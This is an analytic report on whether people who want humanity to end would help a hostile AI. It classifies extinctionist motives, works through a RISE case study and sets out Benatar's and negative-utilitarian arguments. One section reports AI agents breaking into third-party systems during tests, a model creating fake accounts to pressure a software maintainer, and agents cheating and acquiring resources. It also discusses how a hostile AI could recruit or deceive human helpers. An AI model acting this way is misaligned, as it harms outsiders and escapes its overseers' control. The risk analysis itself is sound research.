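# Would people who want humanity to end help a hostile AI? Extinctionist and misanthropic movements assessed

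## What the question is and what an answer requires

Extinctionism is the view that it would be better if humanity, or all sentient life, no longer existed. Its best-known advocates are nonviolent and ask people to stop having children. A few people have committed violence for it or for similar beliefs, including the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025. Separately, researchers and officials who study artificial intelligence worry that an AI system might one day act against humanity as a whole. Such a system might need human help, and some people already say they want humanity gone. The question is whether those people would help the system if they knew it was hostile to humanity.

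A hostile AI might need human help because software cannot do physical work on its own. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, observed that advanced AI existed almost entirely in digital form, so the most immediate dangers were that it would manipulate people or exploit software flaws. A program can write to people and pay them, but to unlock a door or carry a box it must control a machine that can do so, and without one the obvious substitute is a person. A hostile system would depend less on people as more equipment came under software control.

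### The terms

Extinctionism can be voluntary, with people choosing not to reproduce, or involuntary, with someone imposing extinction on everyone else. The most extreme involuntary form is omnicide, the deliberate killing of all or nearly all humans. Misanthropy is a general dislike or condemnation of humankind. It overlaps with extinctionism, but neither view implies the other. A misanthrope may think people are cruel and destructive without wanting them to die out, and an extinctionist may be motivated by pity for people who suffer.

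In this report, a hostile AI is a system that pursues aims incompatible with human survival or human control and acts against people to reach them. This excludes a chatbot that only produces a speech about exterminating humanity, and a system that causes a disaster through malfunction alone. Because the definition covers control as well as survival, it includes a system that aims to rule over people forever, even though that would not give extinctionists what they want.

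An ally is a person who helps a hostile AI knowing what it is and what its goals are. Other people could do the same work for other reasons. A dupe mistakes the AI for something else, perhaps an employer or a friend met online. A hireling works for money and may prefer not to ask what the work is for. A coerced person acts out of fear.

These differences determine what would make each kind of helper stop. A dupe will usually stop on learning the truth. A hireling quits when the pay ends, or on realising that the plan would kill them too. A person under threat has every reason to go to the police if they can do so safely. An ally already knows the truth and helps anyway, so a few allies could matter more than their number suggests.

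The boundary is less clear than the definitions make it look. Suppose an AI told an extinctionist that it meant to end all suffering on Earth, while it was working towards something else. An extinctionist who helped it would be eager and committed but also deceived, and so a dupe. Real cases, if there are ever any, may well look like this, since an AI seeking recruits would have reason to describe its aims in whatever way suited the listener.

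AI successionists often appear in the same discussions as extinctionists. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes and criticises a Vox definition of them as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans then died out. Extinctionists want humanity gone whatever follows, and their reasons don't involve a successor.

### Who has raised the worry

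The fullest early statement is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its chapter on malicious use opens with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released poison on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. They point out that people could deliberately build AI agents with dangerous goals, an agent being a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal. Somebody had already tried this with ChaosGPT, which was crude and ineffective. "Many groups may want to unleash AIs or have AIs displace humanity," they write, adding that releasing such a system could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to harm anyone.

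The groups they have in mind include accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. They also include prominent figures who have spoken of AI as humanity's successor, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom they quote as saying that "we should not resist succession", and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, they report, called AIs humanity's rightful heirs. Others on the list are psychopaths and sociopaths (whom they put at around 3 per cent of the population), workers embittered by losing their livelihoods to automation, and people who kill at random with no history of violence. The mildest group is users who grow attached to a chatbot and demand that it have rights or autonomy.

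Hendrycks and colleagues show that motives for releasing a dangerous AI are easy to imagine and that several of them exist, but they don't estimate how many people would act on one. Their examples are weak evidence about whether people who want humanity to end would help a hostile AI. The 3 per cent is the share of people with a personality type. Worldwide that would be more than 200 million people, nearly all of whom will never attempt a massacre, let alone try to end the species. The chatbot's devoted user wants company and presumably hopes to go on living. Apart from Aum, hardly anyone in the paper wants humanity to end for its own sake. Antinatalists and other philosophical pessimists have argued for exactly that in print, but the paper doesn't list them.

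British officials covered similar ground in a discussion paper the same year. For humans to lose control, they wrote, an AI system would have to be both disposed to reduce human control and capable of succeeding against countermeasures. The disposition could arise by accident in training, or a bad actor could supply it, for example by giving the system the goal of preserving itself. The UK government suggested that such actors might be groups that "simply want to inflict harm on broader society" or raise their profile, which it labelled terrorism, or people who believe that advanced AI systems are "natural successors to humanity". It cited its own counter-terrorism strategy for the first group and, for the second, a talk by Sutton and the website of effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of rapid technological progress. It also warned that bad actors might dismantle safeguards. If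 a safeguard limits what a system can do, people who remove it could end up running more capable systems than responsible users have.

The phrase "AI sympathizers" comes from a Gizmodo news report, *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* (2023), though it is sometimes attributed to the UK government. The officials were more cautious than that coverage suggests. They stated that the paper did not represent government policy and that experts disagreed sharply about the scenario. In the government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, they judged that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from AI, while noting that many experts thought one highly unlikely. For it to happen, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. A human accomplice could conceivably help with any of these,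 though the annex's summary does not discuss who that might be.

Both of these 2023 texts are mainly about a person who makes an AI dangerous, by giving it a bad goal or by letting it loose. That person counts as an ally if they understand what the system will do. An ally could also be someone who comes across an AI that is already hostile and decides to join it. This person may only need the AI to find them, whereas the first needs access to a capable model and enough skill to alter or direct it.

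### Where hostile AI stands in late 2026

In 2023 all of this was hypothetical. Since then, AI agents have broken into real computer systems, and their developers have published accounts of the break-ins.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case of similar severity.

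The error in the test set-up excuses some of this, but it does not excuse a later case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Testers there deliberately switched on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. The case is relevant here because the model tried to pressure a person through false identities and did not need a sympathiser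 to do so.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of agents inside OpenAI to May 2026 and the first intrusions into other companies to July. It also describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The piece marks the anniversary of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are likely to choose the most alarming description available.

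These episodes do not meet the definition of hostility above, because the harm served an assigned task and no aim against humanity has come to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the company's own poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is dangerous, since it means the models were willing to harm outsiders to finish a job. Anthropic's admission of faults in the models matters because the company had also written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that claim, according to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

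The most useful outside opinion on the larger danger comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company had rated this risk "very low" six months earlier. To support its argument, the company also rated as low the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, a claim that bears directly on human allies.

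Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

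Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though they state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A bigger limitation is that a judgement based on limited capabilities goes out of date as capabilities grow, and AI now contributes to that growth. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

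Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are as yet no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on the existing tests may only show that training has taught models to do well on them. The absence of a known hostile AI is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. It also means that the question about allies is conditional: if such a system existed, would people who want humanity to end take its side, and would it matter if they did?

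### The five questions

An answer requires five smaller ones, taken in this order.

1. Who wants humanity to end? The label covers people with very different motives, from compassion to hatred, and the motive decides much of what follows.
2. How many of them are there? Those who hold the opinion and those who would use violence for it need separate counts, because a decision to have no children is no evidence of a willingness to kill.
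3. Would an AI serve their aim? Somebody who wants all suffering to stop, or wild nature to recover, may find that a world run by machines is no improvement.
4. How would the two meet? Either the person has to find or build the AI, or the AI has to find the person, and each must have some reason to believe the other.
5. What could the person add? Help matters only if the AI could not get the same thing more easily by itself, or from a dupe or a hireling.

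The questions form a chain because each applies only to the people who are left after the one before. In symbols, the expected number of allies who make a difference is

$$E = N \times a \times c \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of people who want humanity to end, $a$ the share of them who would regard the AI as serving their aim and would act on that, $c$ the share of those who would come into contact with it, and $u$ the share of those who could contribute something it lacked. Take some invented figures: 100,000 people, of whom one in a thousand would be willing, one in ten of those would make contact, and one in ten of those would be useful. The result is one person. Set any factor to zero and the result is zero, however large the others are. A million willing extinctionists would pose no danger of this kind if none of them could ever make contact, and perfect contact would achieve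 nothing if none of them had anything to offer.

In practice the answers will seldom be exactly zero, and even a very small share of a large group can include someone. The calculation also has to be done separately for each group, because a "no" for peaceful antinatalists is little evidence about a violent cell. For some groups the answer may turn to "no" at the third question, and for others at the fifth. The factors can also affect one another. An AI persuasive enough to find such people might also be persuasive enough to change what they want, which would raise $a$ and $c$ together.

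Even if no extinctionist would willingly help a hostile AI, the AI could still get help by deceiving, paying or threatening people.

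## Sorting people who want humanity to end by their motives

People have wanted humanity to end because they pitied those who suffer, loved wild nature, hated everyone around them, or believed a better world would follow. Their motive affects whether they would help a hostile AI, because it limits what sort of ending they would accept. Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting these people. Most were thinking about weapons rather than help for an AI, and some of their categories apply better to AI than others.

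### Who would press the button

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic decline) described dangerous technologies in detail but dismissed the people who might use them with a word or two, like "psychopaths" or "terrorists". A weapon does nothing until someone uses it, so Torres proposed studying weapon and user together. Agential risk is the part of the danger that comes from people who would choose to cause the catastrophe. Counting weapons isn't enough to judge the danger, because a world full of species-destroying weapons but with gentle inhabitants would be safer than a world with one such weapon and warlike inhabitants.

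Torres then supposed that everyone on Earth had a doomsday button and asked who would press it on purpose. To want extinction, a person would have to want everyone else dead and also not care about surviving. Most states and political terrorists don't meet both conditions. Torres (2016) pointed out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Suicide bombers usually don't meet both conditions either, because they want their own side to survive.

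*Agential Risks* sorts the remaining candidates into five classes: superintelligent AI, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists, rogue states, and "idiosyncratic actors" with a private grievance, such as school shooters. It includes rogue states because Torres also counted people who would cripple civilisation without killing everyone. People who deliberately program an AI to be hostile also count as agential risks, even though the AI would do the killing. Torres kept revising the list. By 2018, according to *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had six classes, with rogue states removed and hostile extraterrestrials and "misguided moral actors" added. The misguided moral actors are chiefly negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering is the most important thing or the only thing that matters.

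The button rules out nearly everyone the police would call a terrorist. It is less good at identifying who is left, because Torres changes what it does from person to person. For James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having babies, it sterilises everyone. For Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs in a campaign against industrial society, it ends technological civilisation and leaves humans alive. Torres's answers are also guesses. Torres thinks the two Columbine school shooters would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone, but wanting to kill one's schoolmates is different from wanting to end the species. Torres found no notable group that wanted to destroy both the whole world and itself.

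Helping an AI also demands more than pressing a button that works at once and never fails. A helper would have to keep going for weeks or months, risk arrest and trust the AI to do what it had promised, so presumably fewer people would help than would press the button.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later dealt with the shifting button by separating aims from motives. A dangerous person may aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a worldwide war or cause extinction, and much the same motive can lie behind any of these aims. An assessor should therefore record both, since knowing that someone is an environmentalist doesn't establish whether they want fewer people, no factories or no humans.

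### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom is mainly concerned with whether there will always be people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves. He calls them the apocalyptic residual. He imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. There is some small chance that a person picked at random would use it, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen, or as part of an extortion plan. People vary so much that some fraction of them will choose almost any act, however self-defeating. Threats of punishment don't deter the apocalyptic residual, because its members have already accepted the cost.

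If each person has probability $p$ of being willing, and $n$ people have access to the means, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual is larger than one person in a million. Taking exactly one in a million gives these results:

| People with access | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
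| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The result depends mainly on how many people have access. Torres has a similar calculation, in which 500 people have access to a doomsday button and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting it off by accident, making disaster within the decade 99 per cent likely. If the 500 pressed it only on purpose, and one person in a million was willing, the chance would be 0.05 per cent.

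Bostrom also suggests that halving the residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people a catastrophe would require. Suppose the residual is 8,000 people, and the number needed could be anything from one upwards, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of 8,000, which is 3.9. For 4,000 people the logarithm is 3.6, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

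The same reasoning applies to an AI's allies. Halving the number of extinctionists halves the expected number of allies. But if the AI needs only one ally and the expected number was ten, halving it lowers the chance of finding at least one only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. If the expected number was 0.1, the chance roughly halves, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. So whether trying to talk people out of extinctionism is worthwhile for this purpose depends on whether potential allies are already plentiful.

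One in a million is a guess, and the people it covers are not all extinctionists. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The figure therefore includes extortionists who would risk devastation but hope to survive and spend the money. The formula also treats people with access as a random sample, which they often are not. Bostrom notes that if only certain laboratories could use a dangerous technology, screening their staff would help for a while.

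Membership of the residual can also change. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom pays little attention to what makes someone join it, and proposes that totalitarian rule and ideas radicalise a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth. She is close to the kind of ally this report considers, since she knowingly calls in a hostile power. But the novel shows only that such a path is imaginable, and Ćirković gives no count of real people who have taken it.

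### Beliefs that a group can share

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among 8 billion people at least a handful will decide to exterminate the rest. But they argue that one person would find this much harder than a group would, and that in most cases everyone in the group would have to want it. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of family obligation, a love affair or a taste for thrills. Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that few if any of these motives would bring someone to accept the destruction of the world. That leaves ideology. Few ideologies call for destroying the world, and Kallenborn and Ackerman name three as the most plausible.

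Cathartic utopianism is the belief that the present world is corrupt and must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others expect everyone to die physically and something immortal to remain. The danger comes from activists who think they must start the destruction themselves, not from passive believers, who prepare and wait.

Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least its civilisation, must end so that other life can flourish. They draw on deep ecology, the view that living nature has value apart from its use to humans.

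Strong negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering is all that matters morally, which could make killing everyone seem kind. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted it as a platform. *Who shapes global risk* puts efilism, an offshoot of antinatalism, in the same category and links it to the 2025 Palm Springs bombing.

These categories suit an intelligence agency deciding which groups to watch. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, the same two researchers advise agencies to reserve some capacity to look for new groups with apocalyptic or negative utilitarian motives.

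The claim that groups are rarer than individuals is convincing, within limits. If one person in a million were willing and people met at random, both people would be willing in one pair out of a trillion. But people with unusual beliefs don't meet at random, and the internet helps them find one another. A leader can also hide the real aim from followers. More importantly, a capable AI could do much of the work for which a lone extinctionist would otherwise need comrades, so the scarcity of like-minded people would offer less protection.

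### Whose intention it is

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined catastrophes by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Each case goes into the first class that fits, in this order: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, the AI itself. Whoever intended to kill need not have meant to kill everyone. If a government starts a war that ends up killing nearly all humans, that counts as intentional omnicide by a state.

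This classification is a good way to make sure that no kind of disaster has been forgotten, but it separates people and AI systems even when they work together. Suppose an AI plans to exterminate humanity and a person who wants the same thing helps it. The case counts as omnicide by an individual, because individuals come before AI in the order. If the helper didn't know about the plan, the case counts as omnicide by the AI, even though the AI may have done exactly the same things.

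Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI is more informative about helpers. In it, an AI obtains the code of a more capable system by sending a robot with a bag of cash to an employee, who takes the bribe partly out of fear. Later a large minority of humanity accepts AI rule, "seeking to ally with a rising power rather than oppose it", and the AI systems eventually kill them too. None of these people want humanity to end, and the plot doesn't need anyone who does. The story is invented, so it is not evidence of what would happen.

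Extinctionists appear instead in the story about individuals, where they have four motives. Some want to punish humanity for unforgivable evils such as genocide or harm to the environment. Others want to end suffering, clear the way for AI to replace humans, or feel the power of killing everyone.

### A worked case: RISE

In November 1971 two young men in Chicago, Allen Schwander and Stephen Pera, had a group called RISE and planned to poison the city's water supply. A police informant remembered that the letters stood for Reconstruction, Society and Extermination, but could not recall what the I meant. According to a case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), Schwander argued in a six-page manifesto that people were ruining the Earth and themselves, and that nature could survive only if everyone died except a select few who would live in harmony with it. He reportedly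 envisaged eight couples surviving to repopulate the Earth. The plot was foiled and both men fled to Cuba.

Schwander would not have pressed the button in Torres's test, which would kill every human, because he meant to be one of the sixteen survivors. He was omnicidal in the ordinary sense, which covers killing nearly everyone, but he was not suicidal. Critch and Tsimerman would attribute the intention to individuals. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat RISE as radical environmentalists, which fits the reasons given in the manifesto. The plan also fits cathartic utopianism, because it would destroy a corrupt world and leave a small elect to begin again. An assessor would need both labels to describe the group's motives fully.

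RISE's plan to leave survivors limited the methods it could use. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, people who mean to repopulate the Earth need it to remain habitable. The method also had to spare the sixteen. The same conditions would limit what RISE could have wanted from an AI. A system that meant to kill every human or cover the land with machinery would have been Schwander's enemy. It could have won his help only by lying to him, which would have made him a dupe.

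The plot would not have achieved the manifesto's aim. Even if it had killed all of Chicago's about 3.4 million inhabitants, more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would have survived. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* nevertheless includes RISE as one of six past incidents, and stresses how few terrorists have even contemplated using biological agents.

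### What a motive predicts

A stated motive is a poor guide to whether someone will become violent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the Earth would be better off without people, much as Schwander did, but it rejects violence and coercion. Estimating how often a belief leads to an attack requires knowing how many people hold it and do nothing, and catalogues of dangerous people don't record that. Torres compiled one such catalogue, listing people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone. The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that it leaves out people who hold the same view, or feel the same wish, but have kept quiet.

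Apocalyptic language can also mislead about whether a group wants humanity to end. *Who shapes global risk* cites Justin Meggitt, who argues that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false positives, because groups such as Islamic State use more or less apocalyptic language depending on what helps them recruit and bargain. It also cites Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example of a group that wanted to end the world. He concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards, not to annihilate humanity.

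Motives are a better guide to what a person would refuse to do. Torres reasons that a negative utilitarian would avoid any method likely to leave survivors in misery, while an eco-anarchist like Kaczynski would avoid one that destroyed the natural world he wanted people to return to. These predictions are deduced from doctrine and assume that the person thinks consistently. They still help in judging who might side with a hostile AI, because a person who understood the AI's aims and found them repugnant would have no reason to help it.

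Many people have no doctrine to reason from. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, wrecked buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004 after a long zoning dispute, and said that God had asked him to. Torres classes him as an idiosyncratic actor, along with the school shooters, and thinks this class may have the most potential members. It is also the class in which it is hardest to infer what people want from how they are classified.

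### Five classes

The most useful division for judging who might side with a hostile AI is by what people want and what they think should remain after humanity ends.

| Class | What the person wants | What should be left |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | An end to suffering, or to the wrong of creating people | No humans; for some, no sentient life |
| Ecological | Relief for other species and wild places | Living nature, perhaps with a few humans |
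| Anti-technological | The end of industrial or digital technology | Humans living without it |
| Nihilistic | Destruction, revenge or notoriety | Nothing in particular |
| Apocalyptic | The destruction of a corrupt world | The chosen, on Earth or beyond it |

The classes describe motives and include both peaceful and violent people, so each person also needs a separate entry for what they have done or threatened. Most anti-technological extremists don't want humanity to end. The table includes them because some have killed for their cause and ecological extremists often share their hatred of industry. It excludes successionists, who want AI to replace humans, unless they also hold one of the listed motives.

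Mixed cases are classified by the aftermath the person has in mind. RISE is ecological because Schwander wanted to save nature and the sixteen intended survivors were to live by its rules, though an assessor should note the planned survivors beside the label. Someone whose reasons contradict one another, or change from month to month while the wish to destroy stays the same, belongs with the nihilists. Heemeyer fits none of the five categories because his quarrel was with a town.

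## What voluntary extinctionists, antinatalists and efilists believe

Most published arguments for human extinction are arguments against having children. They come from an environmental movement, academic philosophers and a small online following, and nearly everyone who makes them condemns killing. A few others have started from much the same premises and accepted killing. To tell the two groups apart, an assessor has to know what each doctrine claims and which further belief would turn it into a reason for violence.

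### The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". According to its website, the biosphere would return to good health, and crowding and shortages would ease along the way. Its founder, Les Knight of Portland, Oregon, described the stages he expected in the movement's newsletter, *These Exit Times* (Knight 1991). Population growth would stop accelerating, perhaps as early as the start of the twenty-first century, and then the population would begin to shrink. Surviving wildlife would spread back into the space people left. He thought each human life would become more valuable as people grew rarer, so he expected the last generations to live well.

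Niall Liszt points out in the essay *The World* (Eulogies for Everyone, 2026) that a volunteer need only believe that human existence harms the biosphere, and need not think life is bad for the person living it. The movement describes its volunteers as people who care about life on the planet, and it rejects the label of misanthropy.

The movement objects to killing partly on practical grounds. News & Review's *The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement*, a short notice of the website, reports the view that killing people would just raise the birth rate, so contraception is the better method. This is a reasonable argument against a massacre that leaves survivors, but not against killing everyone. The movement's other condition, that every person must choose, rules that out. It also means that a few couples who kept having children could keep humanity going indefinitely, and volunteers could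 only keep trying to persuade them to stop.

The rule of consent applies only to humans. Knight has said that people should phase out domesticated animals, including pets, because they would fare badly without people to keep them, but he would leave wild animals alone.

### Benatar's argument against starting lives

The most influential academic antinatalist is David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, whose book *Better Never to Have Been* came out in 2006. He holds that coming into existence always harms a person, however well their life goes. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, he restates his main argument by comparing a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

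| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

In the top row, the absence of pain is better than its presence, so never existing has an advantage. In the bottom row, pleasure is good for X if X exists, but if X never exists, nobody is deprived of it, so existing has no advantage to offset the pain. In the right-hand column, "good" means better than (1), and "not bad" means no worse than (2). For anyone who accepts all four entries, the amounts of pain and pleasure don't affect the conclusion, so even a life of bliss with a single pinprick would be worse for X than never existing.

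A natural objection is that the last cell should count as zero, so a happy enough life would be better than never existing. Benatar answers with an analogy about two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but can recover quickly, while Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it.

He also argues that the table explains four judgements that many people already make:

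- People have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to refrain for its sake.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they didn't.
- Distant suffering is a reason for sadness, whereas the lack of happy people on an uninhabited island is not.

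Benatar acknowledges that the asymmetry alone doesn't establish antinatalism, because it doesn't show how great the harm is. To show that, he separately argues that human lives go much worse than people think. He cites psychological research suggesting that people lean towards optimism, get used to misfortune and judge their lives by comparison with others who have the same troubles. He adds that even if all this were wrong, parents would still be playing Russian roulette with their child's life, since any new person may suffer terribly.

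None of this shows that X, once alive, would be better off dead. The last cell is "not bad" only because there is nobody to miss the pleasure. A living person who dies loses the good things still to come, and that absence is bad for them. Benatar has since added that death is also bad because it annihilates the person, even when it spares them something worse. So a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing. In this sense, he thinks a life starts when sentience begins, at about 28 to 30 weeks of pregnancy. He considers abortion before that point a moral duty, though not one the law should enforce. After it, he thinks the foetus has an interest in continuing to exist that others must weigh.

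The philosopher David Boonin makes one of the strongest objections. He agrees that the table leads to Benatar's conclusion, so he rejects the table. He imagines a couple whose child would have a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain. It is very hard to believe that they would harm this child by having it. Boonin proposes treating pleasure and pain alike, so that never existing is worse for a possible person if the life would have served their interests, and better if it would not. He adds a rule that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make things worse for someone who actually exists at some time. A couple who create a miserable child break this rule because the child exists and is worse off, but a couple who decline to create a happy child do not, because nobody exists to be worse off. Boonin can therefore explain why people have a duty not to create miserable children but no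 duty to create happy ones, without concluding that every birth is a harm.

Benatar replies that Boonin has assumed what he needed to prove, that the lucky child's life serves its interests. He also objects that a rule about right and wrong explains only the judgement about duties, while the other three judgements concern what is good or bad for someone. If never existing were worse for a happy child, there would be something to regret for its sake, and something sad about an uninhabited island. Boonin also doesn't explain why people must avoid making things worse for actual people but need not make things better for them.

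The reply exposes gaps in Boonin's alternative, but it doesn't make the lucky child any easier to pity. Someone more confident about that child than about uninhabited islands can give up the judgement about islands. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, instead accepts that the asymmetry is real but denies that it shows that it is better never to have been.

If everyone followed Benatar's advice, humanity would die out, and he thinks that would be an improvement. He distinguishes extinction through people dying without leaving descendants from extinction through killing, and he doesn't advocate killing. Even his misanthropic argument, which Liszt describes in Eulogies for Everyone's *The Cradle* (2026), concludes only that people have a presumptive duty not to procreate, on the grounds that humans cause so much pain and death to animals and to one another.

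### Negative utilitarianism and the benevolent world-exploder

Benatar's argument depends on what is good or bad for each possible person. A strict negative utilitarian considers only total suffering, so it makes no difference to them whether the total falls because people were never born or because they died.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart replied in a short 1958 paper, *Negative Utilitarianism*, by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that at least some people now alive would otherwise experience before they died naturally. A negative utilitarian would therefore have to call using the weapon the ruler's duty, but Smart thought it would plainly be wicked. He named such a ruler the "benevolent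 world-exploder".

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) notes that Popper sought practical principles of public policy, and that he proposed two others alongside reducing suffering: tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart saw that Popper could call the world-exploder a tyrant. But he thought the reason to resist tyranny was that even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and the explosion would prevent any later misery. He argued that if the principles conflicted, anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to put reducing suffering first.

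Ord distinguishes four versions of the theory, and Liszt works out what each implies about extinction. The objection applies fully only to the strictest versions.

| Version | How happiness counts | When an empty world is better |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all | If there is any suffering to come |
| Lexical | It counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | If there is any suffering to come |
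| Lexical threshold | No amount outweighs suffering beyond a certain point | If there is suffering beyond that point to come |
| Weak | It counts for less than suffering does | If suffering, given its extra weight, exceeds happiness |

Someone who holds the weak version could well think humanity's future is worth having, so an assessor learns little from knowing only that a person prioritizes reducing suffering.

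One kind of reply is practical. In smaller cases, such as a doctor who could kill one patient for organs that would save five others, utilitarians have answered that killing is unlikely to have the best results in real life, or that people do better by keeping to firm rules than by calculating each time. A negative utilitarian can give the same answers. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins added that living matter might emerge again and evolve, so a world-exploder would have to destroy the possibility of life as well as all existing life. These are good reasons for a real person not to try, but they don't answer Smart, because he stipulated a weapon that works.

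Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, changes the theory instead. He measures harm by frustrated needs, not by pain alone, and adds respect for autonomy and a limit on what anyone may do to others to reduce total harm. Häyry wants humanity to die out, but only if people choose it with full information and without coercion or manipulation. His version forbids the world-exploder from acting, but it does so by giving up the idea that suffering is all that matters, an idea a strict negative utilitarian would refuse to abandon.

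Knutsson (2019), the critic of Torres's catalogue mentioned earlier, defends the theory by pointing out that ordinary utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, face a very similar problem. They would have to approve of killing everyone painlessly if the killer could replace the victims with beings who had slightly more well-being overall, such as genetically modified people or sentient machines. This would be true even if the world were already a paradise without suffering.

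The two theories can be written as rules for choosing between outcomes, where $H$ is total happiness and $S$ total suffering:

$$\text{ordinary: maximise } H - S \qquad\qquad \text{negative: minimise } S$$

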